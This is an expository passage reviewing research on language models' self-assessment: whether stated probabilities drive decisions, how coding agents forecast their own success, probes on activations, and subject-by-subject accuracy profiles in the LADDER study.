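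The models in this experiment also get feedback only on the contracts they accept, so a model that becomes too cautious gets little evidence of its mistake. Nine contracts are too few to show whether the models that learned to decline would eventually have declined too often.

### Do choices follow the stated probabilities?

To check whether the models acted on the probabilities they stated, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's running profit when each was offered, from −$8 to $8. Within each group, they found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. For every model, nearly all the choices fell on the right side of the cut-off. The researchers conclude that the models chose about as rationally as their estimates allowed, and that the bad decisions came from the estimates.

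However, the test is fairly easy to pass. A model that accepts nearly everything will fit a very low cut-off almost perfectly. The models also wrote the probability just before the decision, on the same line, so a model could make its decision match the probability. The test also allows any cut-off, although only 50% maximises average profit.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set a harder test by varying the penalty for wrong answers. Their models could answer an exam question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. By the same reasoning as before, a model should abstain below 91% confidence when the penalty is 10 points, and below 99% when it is 100.

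The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average confidence of 76%. With penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of its decisions agreed with the rule. Its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.61. When the researchers applied the rule to its stated confidence, the score rose to −0.03. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

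These results are compatible with Barkan and colleagues' findings, because the contracts always had the same $1 reward and $1 penalty. A model could follow one fixed cut-off perfectly on those contracts and still fail to move it when the penalty for a mistake became ten times as large. Faulty probabilities were therefore not the only problem, since on these exams the models stated useful doubts and then did not act on them.

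More capable models seem to do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models how likely uncertain events were, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and then asked for 13 decisions that depended on the same event. For the strongest models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the information about a decision that the researchers could extract from all the other responses. The researchers also gave the models a probability cut-off for their decisions, either directly or by specifying how bad each kind of mistake would be or the odds of a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed cut-offs in all three versions, while weaker models strayed further. But the cut-offs ran only from 5% to 33%, and the events had nothing to do with the model's own success, so the study doesn't show that these models would abstain when a wrong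 answer was much worse than no answer.

All of this evidence is about whether statements and choices agree. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to show that confidence causes the choice. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with an option to abstain, and measured how its internal activity differed between questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident. Adding this difference to its activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. However, they had defined confidence as the margin by which the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the difference they added may have partly encoded the decision itself.

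Their other main result is that, in all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped to predict whether the model would abstain, even after they accounted for the probability it had assigned to its answer. Yet stated confidence was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can therefore predict what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model will succeed, which is roughly what happened with the contracts.

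### Inferring risk aversion

The cut-offs that Barkan and colleagues found were above 50%. They used these cut-offs to estimate each model's risk aversion, which is the economists' term for turning down bets that would make money on average.

They began with a utility function u(w), which gives the value that a contractor places on having a profit of w dollars. At the cut-off p, the contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

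p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging gives the value of the next dollar compared with the last one:

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

If the cut-off is 50%, each dollar is worth as much as the one before, and the contractor is risk-neutral. If it is 80%, each dollar is worth only a quarter as much. Repeating the calculation at each level of profit produces the whole curve, and risk aversion measures how sharply it bends.

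The second equation guarantees that every model's calculated utility rises with profit, because the factor (1 − p)/p is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 100%. Barkan and colleagues nonetheless take this rise as a sign of rationality.

The inferred preferences would also be very strange if taken literally. For a contractor with an 80% cut-off at every level of profit, all the money it could ever gain is worth only a third more than its first dollar, and losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. It would refuse a coin toss that could win it a million dollars or lose it one dollar. *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* points out that a rational agent should care only about average profit when the stakes are small compared with its wealth.

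A simpler explanation is that the instructions told the models to decline any contract on which they were not confident of succeeding. Someone who follows that advice will turn down a contract with a 60% chance of success, whatever they think about money. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study also often required a higher probability when a decision was worded as a bet. Whatever its cause, a high cut-off was useful here because it made up for some of the overestimation, though GPT-4.1 would have needed a cut-off of 97%.

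A high cut-off also explains how a small change in the estimates can change many choices. If a model rates most contracts at about 85% and accepts above 80%, lowering every estimate by 10 points makes it decline most of them. Barkan and colleagues explain the Sonnet models' gains this way. An earlier workshop abstract, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead attributes the gains to the models becoming more risk-averse, which would mean that the cut-off itself rose. The published cut-offs don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers calculated them for each level of profit and combined early and late contracts.

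### Estimates during a longer job

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model has to find and fix a bug in existing code. One task had a technical problem, which left 499. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or Python code. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its fix. The experiment allowed hidden reasoning this time, because a model can't complete these tasks without using the tools.

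All ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested, five from OpenAI and five Claude models, overestimated their success. Most models' estimates did not improve as they learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models overestimated more as they went on, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially more realistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overestimation after the work was finished. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a 73% success rate on completed repairs, but the true rate was 35%.

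A rising average estimate is a mistake in itself. As work proceeds, a good forecaster should become more confident about some tasks and less confident about others, but these changes should cancel out across all the tasks. If 60% of the repairs will succeed, the average estimate should be 60% after both the first tool call and the fiftieth. Each finished task stayed in the average at its last estimate, so the rise can't come from easy tasks dropping out early.

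The Sonnet models' discrimination, measured by AUROC, first improved and then fell below its starting level. It improved because the models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, however, and later in the job it had caught up enough to cause the decline. Anyone using these estimates to stop hopeless jobs would have done best to check them early in the job.

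Several Sonnet models then improved considerably when they reflected on the repair they had submitted. Most of the OpenAI models improved gradually as they worked. Still, the final AUROC was significantly higher than the AUROC after the first tool call in only four of the ten cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. Training may be able to change this pattern. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent at each step for an estimate that matched the eventual outcome made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal.

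When run with reasoning, o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were no better than the other models at estimating their success rate or telling successes from failures, and were sometimes worse. Reasoning models had done much better on Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy questions, whose difficulty is easy to judge. A software repair has to pass tests that the model may not have anticipated, and if the model has misunderstood the fault, further reasoning from the same misunderstanding can make a wrong repair look more convincing.

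## Coding agents' odds of success before, during and after the work

In the repair jobs on SWE-bench Verified, each agent estimated its own chance of success as it worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* instead used a second agent, built on the same model as the first, to make the estimates, and varied how much of the work it could see. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

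Before the work, the estimator had the task description and could read and search the existing code, but it couldn't change or run anything. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done by 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the run. Afterwards, it had the task description and the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), and could read the modified code. In a second version of this last estimate, the estimator had the same information, but the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

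| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

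All but one of these average forecasts were too high, most by more than 25 points. Giving every task a 50% chance of success would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, better than any set of single-task estimates made before or after the work. The best set, which Claude made after looking for bugs, scored 0.26.

Some of the failures may not have been the agents' fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro in which reviewers judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, often because the tests require details that the task description leaves out. If the tests had wrongly failed a sound patch on 30 of the 100 tasks, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below the after-the-fact forecasts. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the broken tasks have lax tests that let incomplete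 patches pass. The success rates are also out of date, because the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Sorting the tasks before and after

The researchers also measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures. The table shows the AUROCs, with 95% intervals where reported.

| | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
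|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

All three models separated their successes from their failures slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. But 100 tasks are too few to establish that the difference is real. The intervals overlap almost completely, and Gemini had only 22 successes to compare with its failures. The agreement among the three models is also weak evidence. If timing made no difference, the early estimates would still be better for all three about one time in eight, and more often if the same tasks misled all the models. Narrowing the intervals from about ±0.12 to ±0.03 would take about 1,600 tasks, more than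 twice the number of public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

The researchers suggest that a finished patch anchors the estimator on how plausible the code looks. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, and the agent had no reference for looking it up. The agent produced a tidy patch that added the new setting and handled different software versions. The after-the-fact estimator judged that the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The plausible-looking name in the code had displaced the original concern, although the estimator still had no way to check the name.

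This example shows how a patch could reassure a model, but the averages don't suggest that this happens generally. Once the patch was available, GPT's average forecast rose by only 3 points, while Claude's fell by 3 and Gemini's by 22.

Bias toward their own work doesn't explain the models' high forecasts either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models gave higher odds to GPT's patches, which had succeeded more often in the main experiment, and both overestimated the success rates of both sets.

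### Confidence falls during the work

The estimators' confidence fell over the course of the run on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. It fell almost equally on runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop would be little help in deciding which runs to stop or step in on. Throughout the work, average confidence in the eventual successes stayed within 5 points of average confidence in the eventual failures. Claude's estimator lost slightly more confidence in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

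A predictable fall in the average forecast is as much a mistake as the predictable rise among the Claude Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, passing the true rate of 27%, so for a while it was close to correct. Halfway through the work, the model's expected calibration error was 0.19, about half that of its ordinary review afterwards, but its AUROC was 0.52, which is close to guessing.

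One likely reason for the uninformative doubt is that unfinished work looks bad even when it will succeed. The estimator had instructions to consider signs of confusion, but a successful repair may also include failed commands and abandoned ideas. After the work ended, the estimator received the patch instead of the record of the work, and Claude's average forecast rose back from 17% to 61%.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied this problem on a much larger scale. Five open models each made eight attempts at 646 questions, most of which required long searches of the web, and reported their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of that confidence was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. The agents often gave up one line of search and began another, 8.5 times per run on the hardest English-language web questions. Confidence was almost unrelated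 to the final outcome until the last detected change of direction, and became more informative afterwards.

On command-line tasks, where early actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less often, the halfway estimates were better. Three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at that point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These results count against any general rule that early estimates are better at separating successes from failures, though the agents were judging their own work, which they could remember. They still forecast their overall success rate poorly. On the web and exam questions, their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while their success rate was 31%.

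Both experiments set their checkpoints as a share of the finished run's length, which isn't known while an agent is still working. This can also leak information about the outcome, because a run's length is related to its outcome and a quarter of a long run is longer than a quarter of a short one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured the leak for one automatic predictor. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 at a fixed turn number with about as much of the run as input.

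### Telling the estimator to look for bugs

Telling reviewers to look for bugs made the after-the-fact forecasts more accurate. In one task, an agent had to make a missing identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. Its patch, which failed, added one line to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that the code assembling the results would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

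Across all tasks, the instruction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

A reviewer could produce this improvement by lowering every estimate, without finding any real bugs. To check, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on patches that passed and patches that failed. GPT's fell by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones, so the instruction lowered its estimates about equally for both. Gemini's fell by 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Reviewers who had found some real bugs would be expected to show this pattern, and both models' AUROCs rose. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the instruction may have added real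 information for these two models, or the results may be due to chance.

Some independent evidence suggests that models know more about bugs than they use. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to make software changes that human developers had once made with a hidden defect. On average, the models completed 61% of the changes, but only 15% without the defect. When the researchers described the defect to them, they resolved it in 91% of cases. Prompting Claude Opus 5 to anticipate problems raised its rate of completing changes without the defect by 11 percentage points, although such prompts often made models worse at the requested change.

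### Repairing the total

For GPT, a little arithmetic did more for calibration than the bug hunt. The researchers took its ordinary after-the-fact estimates and applied Platt scaling, a standard correction for probabilities. It uses tasks with known outcomes to choose two numbers, a and c, and then adjusts every estimate p by the same formula:

ln(new odds) = a × ln(old odds) + c, where odds = p/(1 − p)

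Changing c moves all the estimates up or down, and changing a widens or narrows the differences between them. If a is 1 and c is −1.6, the formula divides all the odds by about five, so an estimate of 73% becomes 35%, 90% becomes 64%, and 50% becomes 17%. As long as a is positive, the order of the tasks and the AUROC stay the same.

Platt scaling reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The 0.01 may overstate the improvement, because the researchers don't report whether they fitted the correction to the same 100 tasks on which they scored it. When an analyst chooses c by the usual method, maximum likelihood, the corrected estimates add up to exactly the number of successes in the tasks used for the fit. On another 100 tasks of the same kind, the total would not be exact, because chance affects the success rate in both sets. With a success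 rate of 35%, the difference between the predicted and actual rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

That would still be far better than GPT's original miss of 38 points. So with some known outcomes, even a badly overoptimistic model can give a decent forecast of the total, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones. But GPT's estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures, so a good fit will also pull most of them toward 35%, making them much like Forecaster A's identical estimates for the support tickets.

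Other work on agents has found the same division between ranking and calibration. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Platt scaling of agents' confidence on simulated customer-service tasks changed the AUROC, which measures ranking, by only 0.3 standard errors, but changed a proper score of the probabilities by 43 standard errors. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats agents' confidence as useful for ranking, but not as a probability until it is recalibrated.

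The correction also applies to only one model. If a newer model forecast 80% and solved 80% of the tasks, dividing its odds by five would lower a correct forecast to 44%.

### Predicting success from activations

Better ranking requires new information, and some researchers have looked for it inside the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used an agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They tested three small open models (6.7 to 14 billion parameters) on 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 short Python problems. Each run could last up to ten turns.

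Their main method records the activations in the network's last layer at the end of each action, such as a command or a query. It averages them over the whole run, leaving out the final submission, and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A simple statistical model called a probe then learns from graded runs which patterns go with success. Finally, Platt scaling turns the probe's score into a probability. The researchers always tested a probe on runs that they had not used to train it, and found these AUROCs:

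| | Command line | Database queries | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In eight of the nine cases, the probe beat two methods based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. The simpler method, which used only the average probability, again shows that good calibration can coexist with little ability to tell successes from failures. For DeepSeek's Python runs, its calibration error was 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

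These AUROCs are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.64 from asking GPT, Gemini and Claude, but the comparison isn't fair because the tasks were shorter, the models were different, and the probes had graded runs to learn from. Mammen and colleagues did not ask their own models how confident they were, so it is unclear whether the probes would have done better than stated confidence. The probes also used activations from the whole run, so they could estimate success only after the work was done. Using the method requires access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models don't normally provide.

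Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the probes may have learned to recognise hard tasks instead of failing runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that solved one real software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate will have an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

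In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used probes on two mid-sized open models to predict whether the current code would pass its tests. The AUROCs on SWE-bench Pro were 0.83 and 0.73. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested probes on repeated attempts from that paper, predicting the final outcome from the first ten turns or fewer. When they compared successes and failures on the same SWE-bench Verified task, the average AUROC was 0.51 for both models.

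Knowing which tasks are hard is enough to forecast a total, or to choose which tasks to give to someone else before work starts. Deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires information about that run. In simulations with one of the two models, stopping runs early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Methods that predict small models' outcomes well may not work for the strongest models. In a separate set of runs by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted outcomes from the visible record of the work, again comparing attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest.

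## Estimating accuracy subject by subject

A team that can check only part of a model's work needs to know where the model is weak, and a domain profile is more useful for this than a total. In October 2026, Yin and colleagues published LADDER, a test of 18 models' profiles across 20 subjects from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 2021. The subjects include anatomy, econometrics and formal logic. Each model went through 50 sessions of 50 questions, drawn from a pool of 25 questions per subject. The researchers then compared profiles made with five levels of information.

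| Level | Information available | Who makes the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Nobody: every subject gets 50% |
| Prior | The names of the subjects | The model |
| Feedback | A session's questions and a simulated user's comments | The model or a statistical method |
| Verified outcomes | The same session, correctly marked | A program that counts |
| Supplied statistics | The measured accuracy in each subject | The model, which only has to copy it |

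Counting verified outcomes gives a perfect profile by definition, because profiles are scored against that same count. Every model also copied the supplied statistics correctly, so the informative comparisons are between the constant, the prior and the feedback.

### How a good score can hide ignorance

The main measure in LADDER is Capability Boundary Fidelity, which is one minus the average miss:

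fidelity = 1 − average of |forecast − accuracy|

A perfect profile scores 1. Two further measures describe the kind of error. Signed bias is overestimation averaged over the subjects, and shape error is the miss that remains after removing the overall level from both the forecasts and the accuracies:

bias = average of (forecast − accuracy)

shape error = average of |(forecast − mean forecast) − (accuracy − mean accuracy)|

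Suppose a model gets 90% of biology questions and 50% of law questions right. The table scores three possible forecasts.

| Forecast for biology and law | Fidelity | Bias | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

A forecast of 70% for both subjects has a fidelity of 0.8 and no bias, but it doesn't show that law is the weak subject. A forecast of 70% and 30% has the same fidelity and is too low overall, but it gets the difference between the subjects exactly right. Someone deciding which answers to check would much prefer the second forecast. A forecast that swaps the two subjects' accuracies still has a fidelity of 0.6.

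### Forecasts without any history

For the prior, the model received a list of the subjects and estimated its accuracy in each. The table shows the results for eight of the models, with fidelities averaged over the sessions. The last two columns show the results when the model, or a simple average, could use a session's feedback.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias of prior (points) | Constant 50% | Prior | Model with feedback | One average of feedback |
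|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | +25 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | +1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | −6 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GLM-5 | 96% | −3 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | −23 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91% | −23 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94% | −37 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
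| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | −68 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Of the 18 priors, 14 beat a constant forecast of 50%. This is easy for a strong model, because if it gets 93% in every subject, any forecast above 50% is closer than the constant. It is harder for weak models, whose accuracy is near 50% anyway. Three of the four priors that failed came from models among the weakest in the study, and the fourth came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

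All ten models that were more than 88% accurate underestimated their accuracy, and seven of the other eight overestimated theirs. The hard-easy effect would produce this pattern, since the same questions are easy for one model and hard for another. The forecasts had little to do with ability. A model's average forecast is approximately its accuracy plus its bias, which is in the mid-80s for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5.5, although Qwen2.5-7B got 61% right and GPT-5.5 got 93%. Across all 18 models, the correlation between average forecast and accuracy is only about 0.1, or 0.3 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

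Some newer models also underestimate their accuracy on visual tasks. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to forecast their accuracy on 11 types of question about images, such as counting objects or reading charts. Of 26 open models, 23 forecast too high, and the average across all 26 was about 12 points too high. But Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast 12 points too low and Claude Sonnet 5.5 18 points too low.

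Recent models are still overconfident on some tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only about 10%. Some of that gap comes from letting the model choose the problems, because its choices would include many whose difficulty it had underestimated.

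### The outlier, and how far to trust the underestimates

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's bias of −68 points means that its average forecast was about 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Yin and colleagues do not explain the figure. The prompt told models to make their estimates "without any interaction history or task outcomes", and DeepSeek may have treated this as an instruction to answer as if it had no knowledge, though this is only a guess. Its forecasts were much higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where they averaged about 86% across ten subjects, as did its accuracy.

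Two other models also gave higher forecasts for MMLU-Pro, the harder test. Claude Opus 4.7's average forecast was about 68% on MMLU and 75% on MMLU-Pro, where it got 76% right. Qwen3.6-Plus's average forecast rose from about 67% to 87%, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was also 87%. A forecaster with a stable estimate of its own ability would have given a lower forecast for the harder test. The size of a model's underestimate therefore probably depends a good deal on the list of subjects and the wording of the question.

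On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 still underestimated its accuracy by 10 points, while GPT-5.4 forecast 84% and scored 60%. Each subject had only 15 questions, so these averages are much more reliable than the figures for single subjects.

The Claude models' underestimates of their accuracy are also uncertain because LADDER counts only replies from which a program could extract one of the four options. For each of the three Claude models, that was fewer than half of the 2,500 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only 914 scored answers. The other attempts don't count as mistakes, so if many of them were failures that a user would have noticed, these models' real error rates were higher and their underestimates smaller. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost no missing answers, so their figures don't have this problem.

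### Which subjects are weak

The shape error shows whether a prior contains any useful differences between subjects. The comparison is a flat profile, which gives every subject the same number, so its shape error is the spread of the true accuracies around their average. When Yin and colleagues combined all of a model's sessions, the prior had a lower shape error than the flat profile for only five of the 18 models. GPT-5.5 had the largest improvement, from 5.1 to 4.2 points. For most of the other 13, replacing the 20 forecasts with their average would have made the profile more accurate.

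The models may still have ranked the subjects correctly, because shape error also rises when a forecast exaggerates the differences between subjects. Suppose a model scores 95% in biology and 91% in law, but forecasts 90% and 70%. It correctly forecasts that law is the weaker subject, but its shape error is 8 points, compared with 2 points for a flat profile.

Kim and Moon avoided this problem by scoring only the order of the forecasts. They took pairs of visual task types and checked whether the one with the lower forecast also had the lower accuracy, giving more weight to pairs that were further apart. The open models' forecasts were right for 52% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With other example questions in the prompt, this rose to 58–68%, so the models had a little information about the order. When the researchers asked directly which of two task types a model would do better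 on, only 42% of the choices were right.

GPT-6.1 Terra's forecasts averaged 86%, close to its actual accuracy of 87%, but its forecasts for individual tasks were poor. Its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large images, one of its best tasks, where it got 94% right. A team using these forecasts to decide what to check would have had people reviewing some of the model's most reliable work.

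Other models' results are a much better guide to which subjects are hard for a model than its own forecasts. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that other models' results had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's accuracy across subjects, compared with 0.06 for the model's own forecasts. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports somewhat better self-assessment, with 16 models showing some knowledge of their stronger and weaker areas. But giving the models their own scores did not significantly reduce how often they went ahead with tasks in their weak areas and failed.

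For the strongest models, little of the variation between subjects on a test like MMLU may be predictable. GPT-5.5's subject accuracies differ from their average by about 5 points. If a model gets 93% right and a subject has 25 different questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.93 × 0.07/25), or also about 5 points. Repeating the same questions in another session doesn't reduce this error. Much of the difference between GPT-5.5's subjects could therefore come from chance in which questions the test contains, which a model could not forecast from the subjects' names.

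*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) had the same shortage of errors with a different kind of profile. It measured how well 33 models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in six groups of MMLU subjects. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's profile on one half had a median correlation of only 0.16 with its profile on the other. Some results for strong models depended on fewer than ten mistakes.

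### What 50 turns of feedback did

A model in use might learn from its users which subjects it is weak in, so Yin and colleagues simulated users with another language model. Each simulated user had expertise in three of the 20 subjects. In those subjects, they instructed it to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In the other 17, it accepted right answers and responded to wrong ones by either accepting them or expressing uncertainty. In one session, Qwen-Plus gave a wrong figure for how many Americans value a free press, and the simulated user thanked it and called the figure reassuring.

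At the end of a session, the model read a shortened record of the questions and comments and estimated its accuracy in each subject. For 15 of the 18 models, this profile was worse than the one made without history. Average fidelity fell from 0.75 to 0.67. GLM-5 got worse by the most, with its average miss growing from about 10 points to 43. Estimating 50% for every subject would have missed by a similar amount, and GLM-5 may have given estimates near 50% wherever the comments left it unclear whether an answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved, and all three had started with a large bias.

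The researchers also gave the feedback to several statistical methods. A fixed set of rules first sorted the comments into positive, negative and unclear. One method then pooled a session's verdicts into a single average, which it used for every subject:

estimate = (positive verdicts + 1) ÷ (all verdicts + 2)

Other methods kept a separate estimate for each subject, some of them also allowing for the user's reliability.

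The single average beat these methods for 14 of the 18 models because most subjects had no verdicts. The rules found a clear verdict on only 5% to 16% of a model's answers, nearly all of them in the user's three areas of expertise. For GPT-5.5, this comes to about eight verdicts per session. Suppose all eight are positive, with three in each of two subjects and two in a third. Applied to each subject separately, the formula gives 80%, 80% and 75% for those subjects, and 50% for the 17 with no verdicts. If the model's true accuracy is 93% in every subject, these estimates are off by an average of 39 points. Pooling the verdicts gives (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which is off by only 3 points.

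The subject-by-subject version of this formula missed by 40 points for GPT-5.5, very close to the invented case. The pooled average missed by 20 points rather than 3, partly because a subject's accuracy within one session is often calculated from only two or three answers and so varies a lot.

The single average did well because it got the level roughly right while the other methods defaulted to 50%, so its success doesn't mean that differences between subjects are unimportant. The four models on which it did worse fit this explanation. Three had accuracies between 42% and 61%, so the default was a good guess. The fourth was Qwen-Max, whose simulated user often confirmed answers by calling them "accurate", which the rules didn't recognise. Only half of the answers with a recognised verdict were correct, although Qwen-Max got 79% right overall.

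When a better set of rules caught about 73% of the verdicts instead of 22%, the single average led for 11 models instead of 14. The subject-by-subject methods can do better than the single average if every answer has a correct verdict. In one such test on GPT-5.5, the best of them reached 0.97, compared with 0.89 for the single average.

### Missing feedback and wrong feedback

To separate the effects of missing and wrong verdicts, the researchers combined each model's 50 sessions and counted the verdicts in each subject. The average fidelity was 0.852. Correcting every wrong verdict raised it to 0.886, and adding correct verdicts for all the remaining answers raised it to 1. By this measure, missing verdicts lowered fidelity by about 11 points and wrong verdicts lowered it by about 3.

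The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of complete feedback. Once every answer has a correct verdict, the forecast and the accuracy it has to match come from the same count, so the fidelity must be 1. The gain would be smaller on new questions.

Missing verdicts also distort accuracy estimates when the answers that do receive verdicts aren't representative. Qwen2.5-7B's answers with a clear verdict were 17 percentage points more accurate than its answers overall. Correcting the wrong verdicts lowered its fidelity from 0.846 to 0.822, because the mistaken criticisms had partly offset this bias. A company that asks customers to rate answers could have the same problem if satisfied and dissatisfied customers reply at different rates.

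In another experiment, three models received a verdict on each of 398 answers. When all the verdicts were correct, GPT-5.5's profile was off by about 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by half a point. Qwen2.5-7B's was off by 16 points because adding up such a long record was too difficult for the smaller model.

Then the researchers reversed a random 30% of the verdicts. GPT-5.5's average miss grew to 28 points, almost exactly the same as that of a program counting the same verdicts. This is what a faithful reading of a bad record produces. A model that is right 93% of the time will appear to be right in

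0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 7% ≈ 67%

of cases. GPT-5.5 could summarise the record well, but it did not correct for the errors in it, and the prompt gave it no estimate of how common they were.

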